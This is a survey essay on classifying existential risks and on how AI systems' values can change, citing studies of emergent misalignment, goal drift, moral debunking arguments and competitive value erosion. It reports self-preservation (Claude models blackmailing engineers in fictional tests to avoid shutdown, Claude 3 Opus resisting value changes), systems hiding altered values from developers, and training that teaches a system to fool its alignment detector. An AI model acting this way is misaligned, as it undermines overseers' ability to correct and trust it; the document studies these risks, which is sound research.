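Law and policy can do little about the first type but much more about the others. The official literature uses similar ideas. For example, the International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) looks at whether a hazard can bypass established emergency responses or erode trust and cooperation.

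The scheme's three parts (hazard, vulnerability and exposure) are hard to separate in practice. Liu and colleagues mention AI as a possible existential hazard, list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, and include AI among the exposures. The scheme works better as a checklist for finding neglected weaknesses than as a way to sort risks.

### Long-term trajectories

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) starts from the path of civilisation as a whole over time, rather than from a danger. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs change its course, and on an astronomical trajectory, it expands into space.

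One can draw these trajectories as lines on a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and some measure of civilisation on the vertical axis. The choice of measure depends partly on ethics. For example, someone who cares about total well-being needs to know the population size, while someone who cares about average well-being may not.

The classes overlap. An AI breakthrough could be both a transformation and a catastrophe, and survivors of a catastrophe might later settle space. The scheme is good at showing how the order and timing of events matter. Soon after a collapse, survivors might still remember how to farm and have productive seeds, but their soil might be damaged and need time to recover. A slow catastrophe gives people longer to adapt than a fast one, though the new conditions may also last longer.

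Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last. Even if nothing else changes it, the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. A civilisation that avoids every sudden disaster must therefore still change to survive in the very long run.

### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

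The two hypotheses make different assumptions about where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it grows. In the decisive case, it starts with a single superintelligent system that can reach almost every part of society and gains power too quickly for anything to check it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do local damage. The damage spreads through only some parts of society, but the problems make one another worse and leave people less able to correct them.

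Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040. In it, AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, helped criminals break into household devices, expanded surveillance and eliminated many jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments dealing with unrest at home can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

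One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but not to expect that survivors could never rebuild.

Accumulation may also be only a route to outcomes that people already recognise, rather than a separate risk. Kasirzadeh calls both types "causal pathways", and both can end in collapse. Classifications by outcome already allowed for slow catastrophes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about losing human influence step by step, discusses the accumulative hypothesis alongside Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolution could slowly erode humanity's core values. Adding accumulative risk to the risk of collapse would count the same futures twice.

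The two routes can also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that vulnerability can build up before a sudden failure, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends with a sudden attack. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats events and gradual trajectories as different ways of examining risk, not as mutually exclusive categories. Kasirzadeh reads Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" as support for the abrupt view, but Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which a slow process can also reach.

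The objection shows that accumulation isn't a separate outcome, but the distinction can still be useful. Kasirzadeh recommends handling decisive risks with central control and emergency plans, and accumulative risks with a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share information. A regulator looking only for a dangerous superintelligence might overlook several smaller problems that make one another worse. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI should include a wider range of causal mechanisms.

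Monitoring would be difficult because nobody knows how much damage society could absorb before a small shock became dangerous. Kasirzadeh acknowledges this and proposes studying it with computer simulations, but the simulations would need realistic assumptions about how the problems interact.

### Existential risk factors

An existential risk factor is an event or condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. It need not be an existential catastrophe itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give Ord's example of a war between great powers. Even if humanity survived it, the war could lead countries to develop and use more dangerous weapons.

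They argue that existing AI could be a risk factor too. Competition over AI might make international cooperation harder, increase the chance of war and lead countries to neglect safety. These effects don't require AI with human-level abilities.

A risk factor can weaken several defences at once. Suppose that, in the example above, a war raises c, g and e by half, to 30, 15 and 1.5 per cent. The probability of extinction then more than triples, from 0.02 to about 0.07 per cent.

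The deadliest accident in aviation history shows how one event can remove protection against another. A terrorist attack at one airport forced planes to divert to a second. The second airport became so crowded that it could no longer keep taxiing planes off the take-off runway, which was a safeguard against collisions, and two planes collided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that slow changes can have a similar effect, for example if growing specialisation leaves communities less able to survive on their own.

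Risk factors don't belong in the same total as the catastrophes they make more likely. If a war would raise the chance of an engineered pandemic, a good estimate of the pandemic risk already accounts for the chance of that war.

### An engineered pandemic in two schemes

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus that could eventually kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class its origin as malicious, its scaling as cascading and its endgame as a vector risk. The table compares the measures that follow from this classification with those someone might choose using Liu and colleagues' scheme.

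| Part of the scheme | What matters in this case | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A small group intends harm | Combat extremism and restrict dangerous information |
| Scaling | The virus spreads from person to person | Detect it early, respond quickly and slow its spread |
| Endgame | People carry it almost everywhere | Maintain isolated, self-sufficient refuges |
| Hazard | The virus itself | Prepare to produce vaccines quickly |
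| Vulnerability | People distrust the authorities, and global institutions are weak | Build trust and strengthen institutions before an outbreak |
| Exposure | Dense cities and fast travel bring people into contact with the virus | Plan ways to reduce contact and travel |

The first three rows follow the disaster in chronological order and help people decide where to stop it. The vulnerability and exposure rows point to ordinary features of society that existed before the terrorists had a plan. For example, public distrust could ruin a vaccination campaign even if the vaccine were excellent. Some measures, such as slowing the spread of the virus, would fit under both schemes.

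If the same virus escaped from a laboratory by accident, its origin would change but its scaling and endgame might not. Safer laboratories and liability insurance would then help, instead of efforts to combat extremism. Rebuilding trust in health authorities would help in both cases and in a natural pandemic.

Some measures against one hazard create others. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance might help catch people engineering a pandemic but also help a totalitarian regime repress its citizens. Someone looking only at the origin of the virus could easily overlook this danger.

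### What makes a cause category useful

A useful cause category has reasonably clear boundaries, covers cases that share a mechanism, and calls for measures that other categories don't.

The boundaries don't need to be exact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the line between "few" and "many" people somewhere around 100,000 or a million, which is vague, but they think most plausible risks involve either far fewer people or far more. The line between decisive and accumulative AI risk is harder to apply because a scenario can easily combine years of gradual damage with a sudden trigger.

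If risks share a mechanism, what people learn about one can help with another. Research on growing food after a supervolcano eruption could also be useful after a nuclear war, because both might block sunlight. The category "unknown risks" is a reminder that a list is incomplete, but it doesn't help in this way, because the risks in it may have nothing else in common.

The most practical test for separating two risks is whether they need different safeguards. Accidental and malicious releases of the same virus deserve separate categories because safer laboratories would do little to stop terrorists with their own equipment. By the same test, a change in an AI system's values deserves its own category if it needs safeguards that other kinds of misalignment don't.

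A category can pass these tests for one purpose and fail them for another. Grouping together all disasters that block sunlight helps someone planning emergency food supplies, but not someone trying to prevent the disasters, because deflecting an asteroid and avoiding a nuclear war are different tasks.

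## How an AI system's values can change

An AI system that starts with good values might later pursue something else. To decide whether this danger needs its own safeguards, we have to distinguish it from changes that look the same from outside. Value change is a shift in a system's final values, the things it pursues for their own sake. A system that changes its beliefs or methods may behave very differently while its final values stay the same.

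### What it means for an AI system to have values

We can ascribe values to a machine without deciding whether it has feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the "intentional stance", which treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals if this helps to predict what it does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use this approach to study AI agents and make no claims about what goes on inside them. Other researchers look inside a system for the causes of its behaviour. But the same behaviour can fit several different values, and an internal feature that causes harmful answers isn't necessarily a goal.

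Suppose a charity gives an AI system the final value of preventing deaths from malaria. For a year the system buys mosquito nets. Then it stops and puts the charity's money into shares. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | How one could tell |
|---|---|---|
| New belief | It learned that a better vaccine is coming and is saving up for it. | It goes back to nets if the vaccine fails. |
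| New means | It gained access to a trading account and plans to spend the profits on nets. | It stops trading if trading loses money. |
| Unusual circumstances | It always cared more about money than about lives, but never had a chance to trade. | An earlier copy does the same when given the account. |
| Plain error | It misread an instruction. | It corrects itself when someone points this out. |
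| Value change | It used to want money in order to save lives and now wants money for its own sake. | No fact about malaria makes any difference to it. |

Only the last of these is a change in final values. Arike and colleagues call this kind of change, in which a means becomes an end, "intrinsification".

If a charity gives an AI system a trading account and the system starts buying shares, people can easily mistake a preference for money that it already had for a change in values. Developers can sometimes test this directly by restoring a copy of the system from before the supposed change and giving it the same account. If the old copy also buys shares, the system already had that preference and the charity was wrong about its values.

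### A system told to do whatever is right

Suppose developers tell a system to do whatever is right, and at first it believes this means making people happy. After long reflection, it concludes that respecting people's choices matters more, and it starts to act differently. It isn't obvious whether the system's values have changed.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) use the term "indirect normative targets" for instructions that pick out values indirectly, for example as whatever the true moral theory endorses. They distinguish values by how they are specified. On this approach, a system that values doing what is right keeps that value when its belief about what is right changes. Similarly, a doctor who wants to cure her patients doesn't change her values when she changes a prescription.

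If training instead gave the system a direct concern for happiness, which it merely describes as doing what is right, then losing that concern changes its final values. If the system would go back to promoting happiness after finding a mistake in the reasoning that changed its mind, it was probably following its view of what is right all along. A system could also lose its concern for what is right while still using the word, for instance if further training taught it to call "right" whatever its users praise.

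A system that sincerely tries to do what is right could be misled by a bad argument into thinking that human survival is unimportant. For the people affected, the difference between this system and one that has stopped valuing human survival may not matter much at first. But a better argument could correct the first system's mistake, while the second would have no reason to be persuaded by it.

### Further training

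Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how general the effect was. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, using 6,000 questions per subject. They asked each model 44 questions on various topics and graded the answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects didn't have this effect. A mix of good and bad examples could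 still cause mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

The graded answers measure conduct. Wang and colleagues also looked for its cause, using a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features. The most important one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. The feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment at that level.

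This is better evidence of a lasting disposition than the answers alone, but a persona isn't a final value. The model might be playing a villain without consistently pursuing a villain's ends. The change was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour didn't fully return to their original level.

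Later studies suggest that narrow training often brings out something the model had already learned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening a single feature. They traced such features to web pages about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could partly predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The system has still changed in these cases, because the original model answers the same questions harmlessly.

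The size of the effect varies a great deal between two studies that graded models' written answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. Each figure is based on 1,344 answers to questions outside the training subject. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six narrowly trained models became significantly misaligned, at 18 per cent, because the training also included ordinary chat data.

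Training can also improve a model's conduct without making it reliable elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a problem with Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. The researchers tried several kinds of further training:

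- About 10,000 examples of an AI system refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.
- Examples in which the system also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.
- Examples of good advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas themselves did as well as the larger set, with 3 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of about 85 million.

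Training on scenarios similar to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, but the model trained on advice did better in those audits too. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude originally misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't prepare it to act with tools, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on patterns from its earlier training, including stories about AI. Claude misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the blackmail came from old dispositions that unusual circumstances revealed, rather than from values changing during use.

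These tests measured behavior in fictional dilemmas. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and asked the models open-ended questions about their values. Models that did better on the questions also tended to blackmail less, so the training seems to have affected more than one narrow habit. But the models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so it is hard to treat either answer as a report of their final values.

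### Long contexts and long-term memory

A model's behaviour can change with the text it is given, even if nobody retrains it. A language model works from a context, which contains its instructions and the conversation so far. Some systems also store notes in a long-term memory and retrieve them later.

Arike and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps to its instructions in a long context. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal, though none directly told it to change. The researchers scored "goal drift" from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) by measuring how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal fell below the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2.

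Agents given a simple instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instruction also told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although it sometimes failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 rounds of trading. This drift seems to have come largely from copying earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, there was little drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased as the strings filled the context. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive,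 because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. Some of the other models identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively, which looks more like error than a change of values. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients, most of the models recovered from the bad example.

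Another of Menon and colleagues' tests shows that "goal drift" can be very different from value change. They told agents to maximise profits, then changed the instruction to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the test because they consistently kept pursuing their original goal of profit. Both trading studies measured conduct against instructions in a prompt. Arike and colleagues explicitly exclude goals that a model acquires through training, which are better candidates for final values. They did ask agents to state their goals after some runs, and the agents that drifted most were more likely to state the wrong one, but such statements may be inaccurate.

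Long-term memory could make changes last beyond a single task. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can turn a mild preference in a system's notes into a strong one. For example, "usually takes the train" might become "prefers trains" and eventually "refuses to fly". In the experiments in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories changed how every tested model used its tools, even when they made up only a small fraction of all memories. Those experiments measured conduct, whereas *DRIFTLENS* (2026) compares the priorities in a model's written reasoning with and without memories about the user. Irrelevant facts shifted those priorities in all four models tested, though an answer could still sound reasonable.

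Many of these changes are better described as new beliefs. An AI travel agent that books trains because its notes wrongly record that the customer refuses to fly still has the goal of pleasing the customer. Memory would change the system's final values only if the notes changed what it pursued as an end in itself, for example by recording a new goal that later copies adopted. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the risk of misalignment spreading while AI systems are in use will grow as they gain persistent memory and keep learning.

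So far, conversation alone seems to have little effect on the values a model expresses. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated characters with assigned values talked to one another. By the stricter of two measures, expressed values shifted in 1.9 per cent of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. Because the values were assigned to fictional characters, the result is at most indirect evidence about a model's own values.

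### Reflection on moral arguments

A system capable of moral reasoning might argue itself out of its values. Dale and Saad examine this using evolutionary debunking arguments, which have two premises, that natural selection shaped some of our values and that it doesn't track moral truth. If both are true, those values are unjustified.

A belief about trees illustrates the reasoning behind debunking arguments. If you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Some debunking arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others target all of morality.

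An argument doesn't have to be sound to change a system's values. If developers never exposed a system to debunking arguments during training, its values might look stable and then shift when it met one in use. Dale and Saad consider several ways to prevent this and find problems with each:

- Developers could remove the arguments from the training data. But the premises are scattered across huge collections of text, and a capable system could find them online. It might also notice the gap and conclude that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good.
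- Training a system to ignore such arguments would probably fail for highly capable systems, while training it to accept all of them would quickly change its values.
- Developers could train it to accept only the good ones, but it might learn the wrong lesson. After accepting that tribal instincts don't justify favouring our own species, it might also give up the importance of friends and family.

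A system whose values changed during training could have a reason to hide the change. If the developers noticed, they might correct it, whereas after release the system could pursue its new values more freely. Dale and Saad compare this to a child with a strict religious upbringing who keeps her doubts to herself until she leaves home. A system might also question its original values because it would know that imperfect humans had shaped them.

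They think it is safer for AI systems to respond too little to these arguments than too much, because people can correct a missed insight later, while a powerful system with badly altered values might leave them no chance to correct it. They tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral and philosophical outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. They also suggest a test, which has no results yet. Three versions of GPT-4 would receive fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unrelated to moral truth, then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget.

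Dale and Saad give good reasons to expect trouble from systems whose values respond to arguments, but not all values do. People who learn that they like sugar because their ancestors needed calories don't usually stop liking it. Similarly, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible could accept every premise about the origin of that desire and still want them. A system told to do whatever is right is much more vulnerable to a debunking argument, but the argument would first change its beliefs about what is right. Its final values would change only if it also stopped caring about doing what is right, or about something else it valued directly.

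### When an old goal no longer fits the world

A system can also learn something that makes the meaning of its goal unclear, which writers on AI safety call an ontological crisis. Suppose developers tell a system to minimise the number of people who die, and people later learn to copy minds onto computers. Running a million copies for a minute and then deleting them would cause a million deaths if every copy is a person, but none if a person survives as long as one copy does.

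An AI system's original goal may not settle what to do in cases nobody had in mind when choosing it. Whichever rule the system adopts for those cases will then be partly new, even if no one has retrained it and it sincerely tries to follow its old goal. This differs from an ordinary discovery, such as learning that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. People could go on wanting water as before, because the new description applied to the same substance.

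In a more extreme case, the thing a system values turns out not to exist. A system designed to save souls might conclude that souls do not exist. It could keep its goal and act on the small chance that it is wrong, or it could adopt the nearest substitute, such as preserving people's memories and characters. Adopting the substitute would arguably change its final values, even though a new belief caused the change.

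### Handover to successors

Values can also change from one system to the next. An AI system that helps build its replacement might keep its own values and still produce a successor with different ones. The system in control would then have different values even though no individual system had changed its own, as can happen when one government replaces another.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes one way a successor can acquire bad traits unnoticed. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then used it to generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, though the numbers looked harmless. Like the studies of narrow training, this is direct evidence about the models' answers, not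 their final values. But it shows that checking the material passed on to a successor may not be enough to keep bad traits out.

The models that inherited drift from GPT-4o mini are a milder example, since they received only a record of another agent's work. If many systems compete, those that spread most successfully could also shape the values of later generations, even if nobody intended this.

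### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

One small accidental change might not matter, but a system could go through thousands. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that if developers' tests are fixed and unreliable, an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even when developers keep selecting for alignment.

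A hypothetical system called Agent-0 has a memory that grows over months of work. Its attitudes shift, sometimes because it deliberately reconsiders its values and sometimes for no clear reason. Developers can correct only the bad changes they detect, so hidden misalignment gradually becomes more common.

Part of the argument is an analogy with heat. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random motion will cool it unless a burner keeps supplying energy. An aligned system may also be in an unusual state, and random changes might push it out of that state. But, as Clymer and colleagues point out, misalignment that passes every test is also an unusual state, so it isn't clear why a system should drift towards it.

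Clymer and colleagues explain that drift toward secret misalignment would make sense if three further claims were true: there are far more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, training can move from one kind of model to the other without a noticeable loss of performance, and long training tends to end up in the larger group. They know of no experiments that have tested these claims.

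To see how fast values might drift, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has a fixed chance of becoming misaligned at every step, and its misalignment is either detectable or not. Developers replace the misaligned agents they detect with aligned ones, whose traits come from the current population. Drift slows because agents that drift quickly and detectably are soon removed. The aligned share falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 20 and 40. But if few agents are naturally stable, much more hidden misalignment builds up before the drift slows.

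They also built a simple model of training in which a detector rewards the system for appearing aligned. Each correction makes the system slightly more aligned, but also teaches it to make the detector slightly less accurate. Eventually a half-misaligned system can get a perfect score. But the system stays aligned if fooling the detector carries a large enough penalty, for instance because it damages parts of the system that are useful for other tasks.

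Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment on real models to test whether misalignment grows when nothing in the training selects against it. They fine-tuned models and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting themselves. In one, an AI system advising on a proposed law to require off-switches for advanced AI can either give an accurate assessment or exaggerate the technical difficulties to protect its own freedom to operate. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed little drift. Misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell, which isn't what the hypothesis predicts. Clymer and colleagues call the results mixed and inconclusive.

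The experiment tested conduct by measuring which of two written options a model chose. Westover's *alignment drift notes* describe a stricter design that would also check whether the model can still tell what common-sense morality requires. Without that check, more bad answers might only mean that the training had damaged the model's abilities. The notes also warn that a model might treat an email about a dilemma as role play and not believe that anything is at stake.

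Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their training lasted through later reinforcement learning, though the later training itself rewarded harmless behaviour. A reader of the post objects that bad behaviour caused by rewarding task completion isn't drift, because the developers have trained the system towards a different goal. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but a previously aligned system would still have changed its values.

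### Why a capable agent might protect its values

There is a general reason to expect final values to be stable in a sufficiently capable agent, because it would judge any change to them by the values it already has. Suppose a system values forests for their own sake and learns that its developers plan to make it value timber production instead. It expects 100 square kilometres of forest to survive if it keeps its present goal and 20 if it doesn't. By its present goal, the change would mean losing 80 square kilometres of forest, so the system has a reason to prevent it, even though the future system would be satisfied with the result.

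Many values give an agent a reason to resist having them modified, which Dale and Saad mention as an obstacle to correcting AI systems. This applies to bad values as well as good ones. There is some evidence of such resistance in existing models, including an experiment cited by Arike and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values, although no one had instructed it to.

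However, an agent can protect its values only if it foresees the change. Someone who hasn't heard an argument can't easily know whether it will convince them, and few people would have predicted that training a model on bad car advice could make it suggest robbing banks. Gradual changes are particularly hard to notice because an agent may judge each new change by values that earlier changes have slightly altered.

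An agent may foresee a change in its values and still be unable to stop it. Developers control a model's training, and a system that builds a more capable successor has to solve much the same alignment problem they faced. A model might try to protect its values by behaving as the developers want during training, but a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog suggests why even this could fail. If the only effect of a hidden goal during training is to make the model play along, training can't favor that goal over others with the same effect. Random changes could then replace it with one of them.

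Some agents also want their values to change. Dale and Saad give the example of addicts who seek help to get rid of their cravings. An AI system might prefer values that were easier to satisfy, and seek out arguments that would lead it to adopt them. A system that wants above all to do what is right would have no reason to protect a moral view it had come to think was wrong.

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that more advanced systems could protect themselves by comparing their goals with stored originals. This would catch accidental changes to a goal, but it wouldn't help a system decide what "death" means once minds can be copied, because the original goal is just as ambiguous.

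## Value change through competition and through influence on people

An AI system that compares its goals with a stored original might keep the same final values forever. The values that shape the world could still change without a change inside any one AI system, because systems with other values might multiply faster, or the people who use the system might come to want different things.

### How competition can erode values

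In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom explains how a civilisation could lose what it values without anyone deciding to give it up. Some agents, whom he calls "hobbyists", spend part of their resources on things that don't help them grow, perhaps music or friendship. Agents without hobbies can put everything into growth, so they own a larger and larger share of the world.

Suppose both types earn 3 per cent a year on what they own. The hobbyists spend a third of their earnings on hobbies, so their resources grow by 2 per cent a year. The others reinvest everything, so their resources grow by 3 per cent. At the start, the hobbyists own 99 per cent of all resources.

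| Year | Hobbyists' share of all resources | Hobbyists' resources compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | the same |
| 250 | 90% | 141 times |
| 500 | 43% | about 20,000 times |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | about 400 million times |

The hobbyists lose their majority after about 470 years, although none of them has changed their mind. They are far richer by then, so their loss is only relative. Bostrom thinks this could happen if property rights were almost perfectly secure, which seems hard to achieve over cosmic distances. Whether this relative decline would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much potential is lost as other types come to dominate. If property rights were less secure, the hobbyists could also lose wealth in absolute terms and eventually die out.

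Biological evolution is too slow for people to notice much of this today, because human generations are at least about fifteen years apart. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly. They might also foresee which traits will win and adopt them immediately instead of waiting for competitors to overtake them. Individual minds would then change their values too, though the process doesn't depend on this.

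Bostrom argues that competition may not favor what we value in the future, even though it produced creatures who play and make friends. Play presumably evolved because it was useful, and nothing guarantees that the most useful activities of the future will also be ones we value, or even that they will involve consciousness. The rise of humans from simple organisms doesn't show that evolution generally leads to valuable things, because if evolution hadn't produced intelligent life on Earth, nobody would be here to notice.

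### The race for space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), economist Robin Hanson applies similar reasoning to the settlement of other stars. He imagines colonists who settle around a star, build up resources and then send ships to stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, only the colonists who sustain the highest average speed will stay near the frontier.

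Suppose suitable stars are 10 light-years apart and each trip takes 100 years. Colonists who spend 100 years at each star before moving on advance 10 light-years every 200 years. Colonists who leave after 50 years advance the same distance every 150 years. After 30,000 years, the first group has travelled 1,500 light-years and the second 2,000. The second group reaches each new star first, even if everyone in both groups keeps their original values.

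Hanson's model needs only weak assumptions about technology, because selection acts on whatever strategies the colonists have. But the model describes colonies at the frontier, and those further back could live differently if the race left them enough resources and they could defend what they had. In Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures coordinate within a tribe, but both mostly compete on larger scales.

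### Does humanity choose its future?

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for this danger. In *AI Governance* (2020), he starts from the worry that companies racing to build advanced AI will neglect safety. The same pressure applies to anything else people value that makes whoever protects it less competitive. His possible present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, competition might lead to the spread of countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values.

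The present-day examples are stronger evidence that people lose things they value than that their final values change. A company might sell its customers' data only because its rivals do, and its managers might welcome a law that banned the practice for everyone. But if managers who cared about privacy kept losing their jobs to managers who didn't, the values of the people in charge would change too.

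In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Elections and markets that people deliberately set up for some purpose don't count. The term applies whether the result is good or bad.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away or take up farming, or they died. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this change, but humanity had no way to make the choice.

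The modern world seems to offer counterexamples. Religions and constitutions last for centuries without obviously making anyone more competitive, and many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure might be temporary. First, people today are much richer than they need to be to survive, but once economic growth reaches its limits, a growing population could push incomes back towards subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out practices that are disadvantageous at any one level of technology, but competition would weed them out if technology stopped improving.

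### What could stop the selection

Bostrom suggests that a society could shape the competition so that hobbyists do well. In the example above, a tax that took a third of the other type's earnings would slow their growth to 2 per cent, and each type's share would stay the same. But a tax in one country wouldn't be enough, because untaxed agents elsewhere would eventually outgrow everyone who paid it. Bostrom therefore thinks the only solution may be a "singleton", meaning a world with a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. That agent could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and many different groups could live under it.

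Assadi adds two alternatives. The first is strong coordination without a world government. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved one place each day. They enforced the system themselves. The second is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had such an advantage until farmers learned to navigate the oceans.

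If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these three conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions are absent. If each is 50 per cent, the result is 12.5 per cent. To get it down to 1 per cent, someone would have to be about 78 per cent confident of each condition in turn. Assadi offers no estimate of his own, but concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a lot of confidence about very uncertain matters. He also notes that the figure should be lower if humanity might die out or lose control to AI first. With a 10 per cent chance of that, 12.5 per cent becomes 11.25 per cent.

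AI could help with coordination. Leaders might use AI assistants to negotiate, or rival countries might jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi is less confident, because the workings of a large neural network may be as hard for other systems to understand as a brain is for us. Someone could also hide a trick in jointly built software. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write a legitimate-looking program for checking whether countries were dismantling nuclear warheads. The winning entry could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

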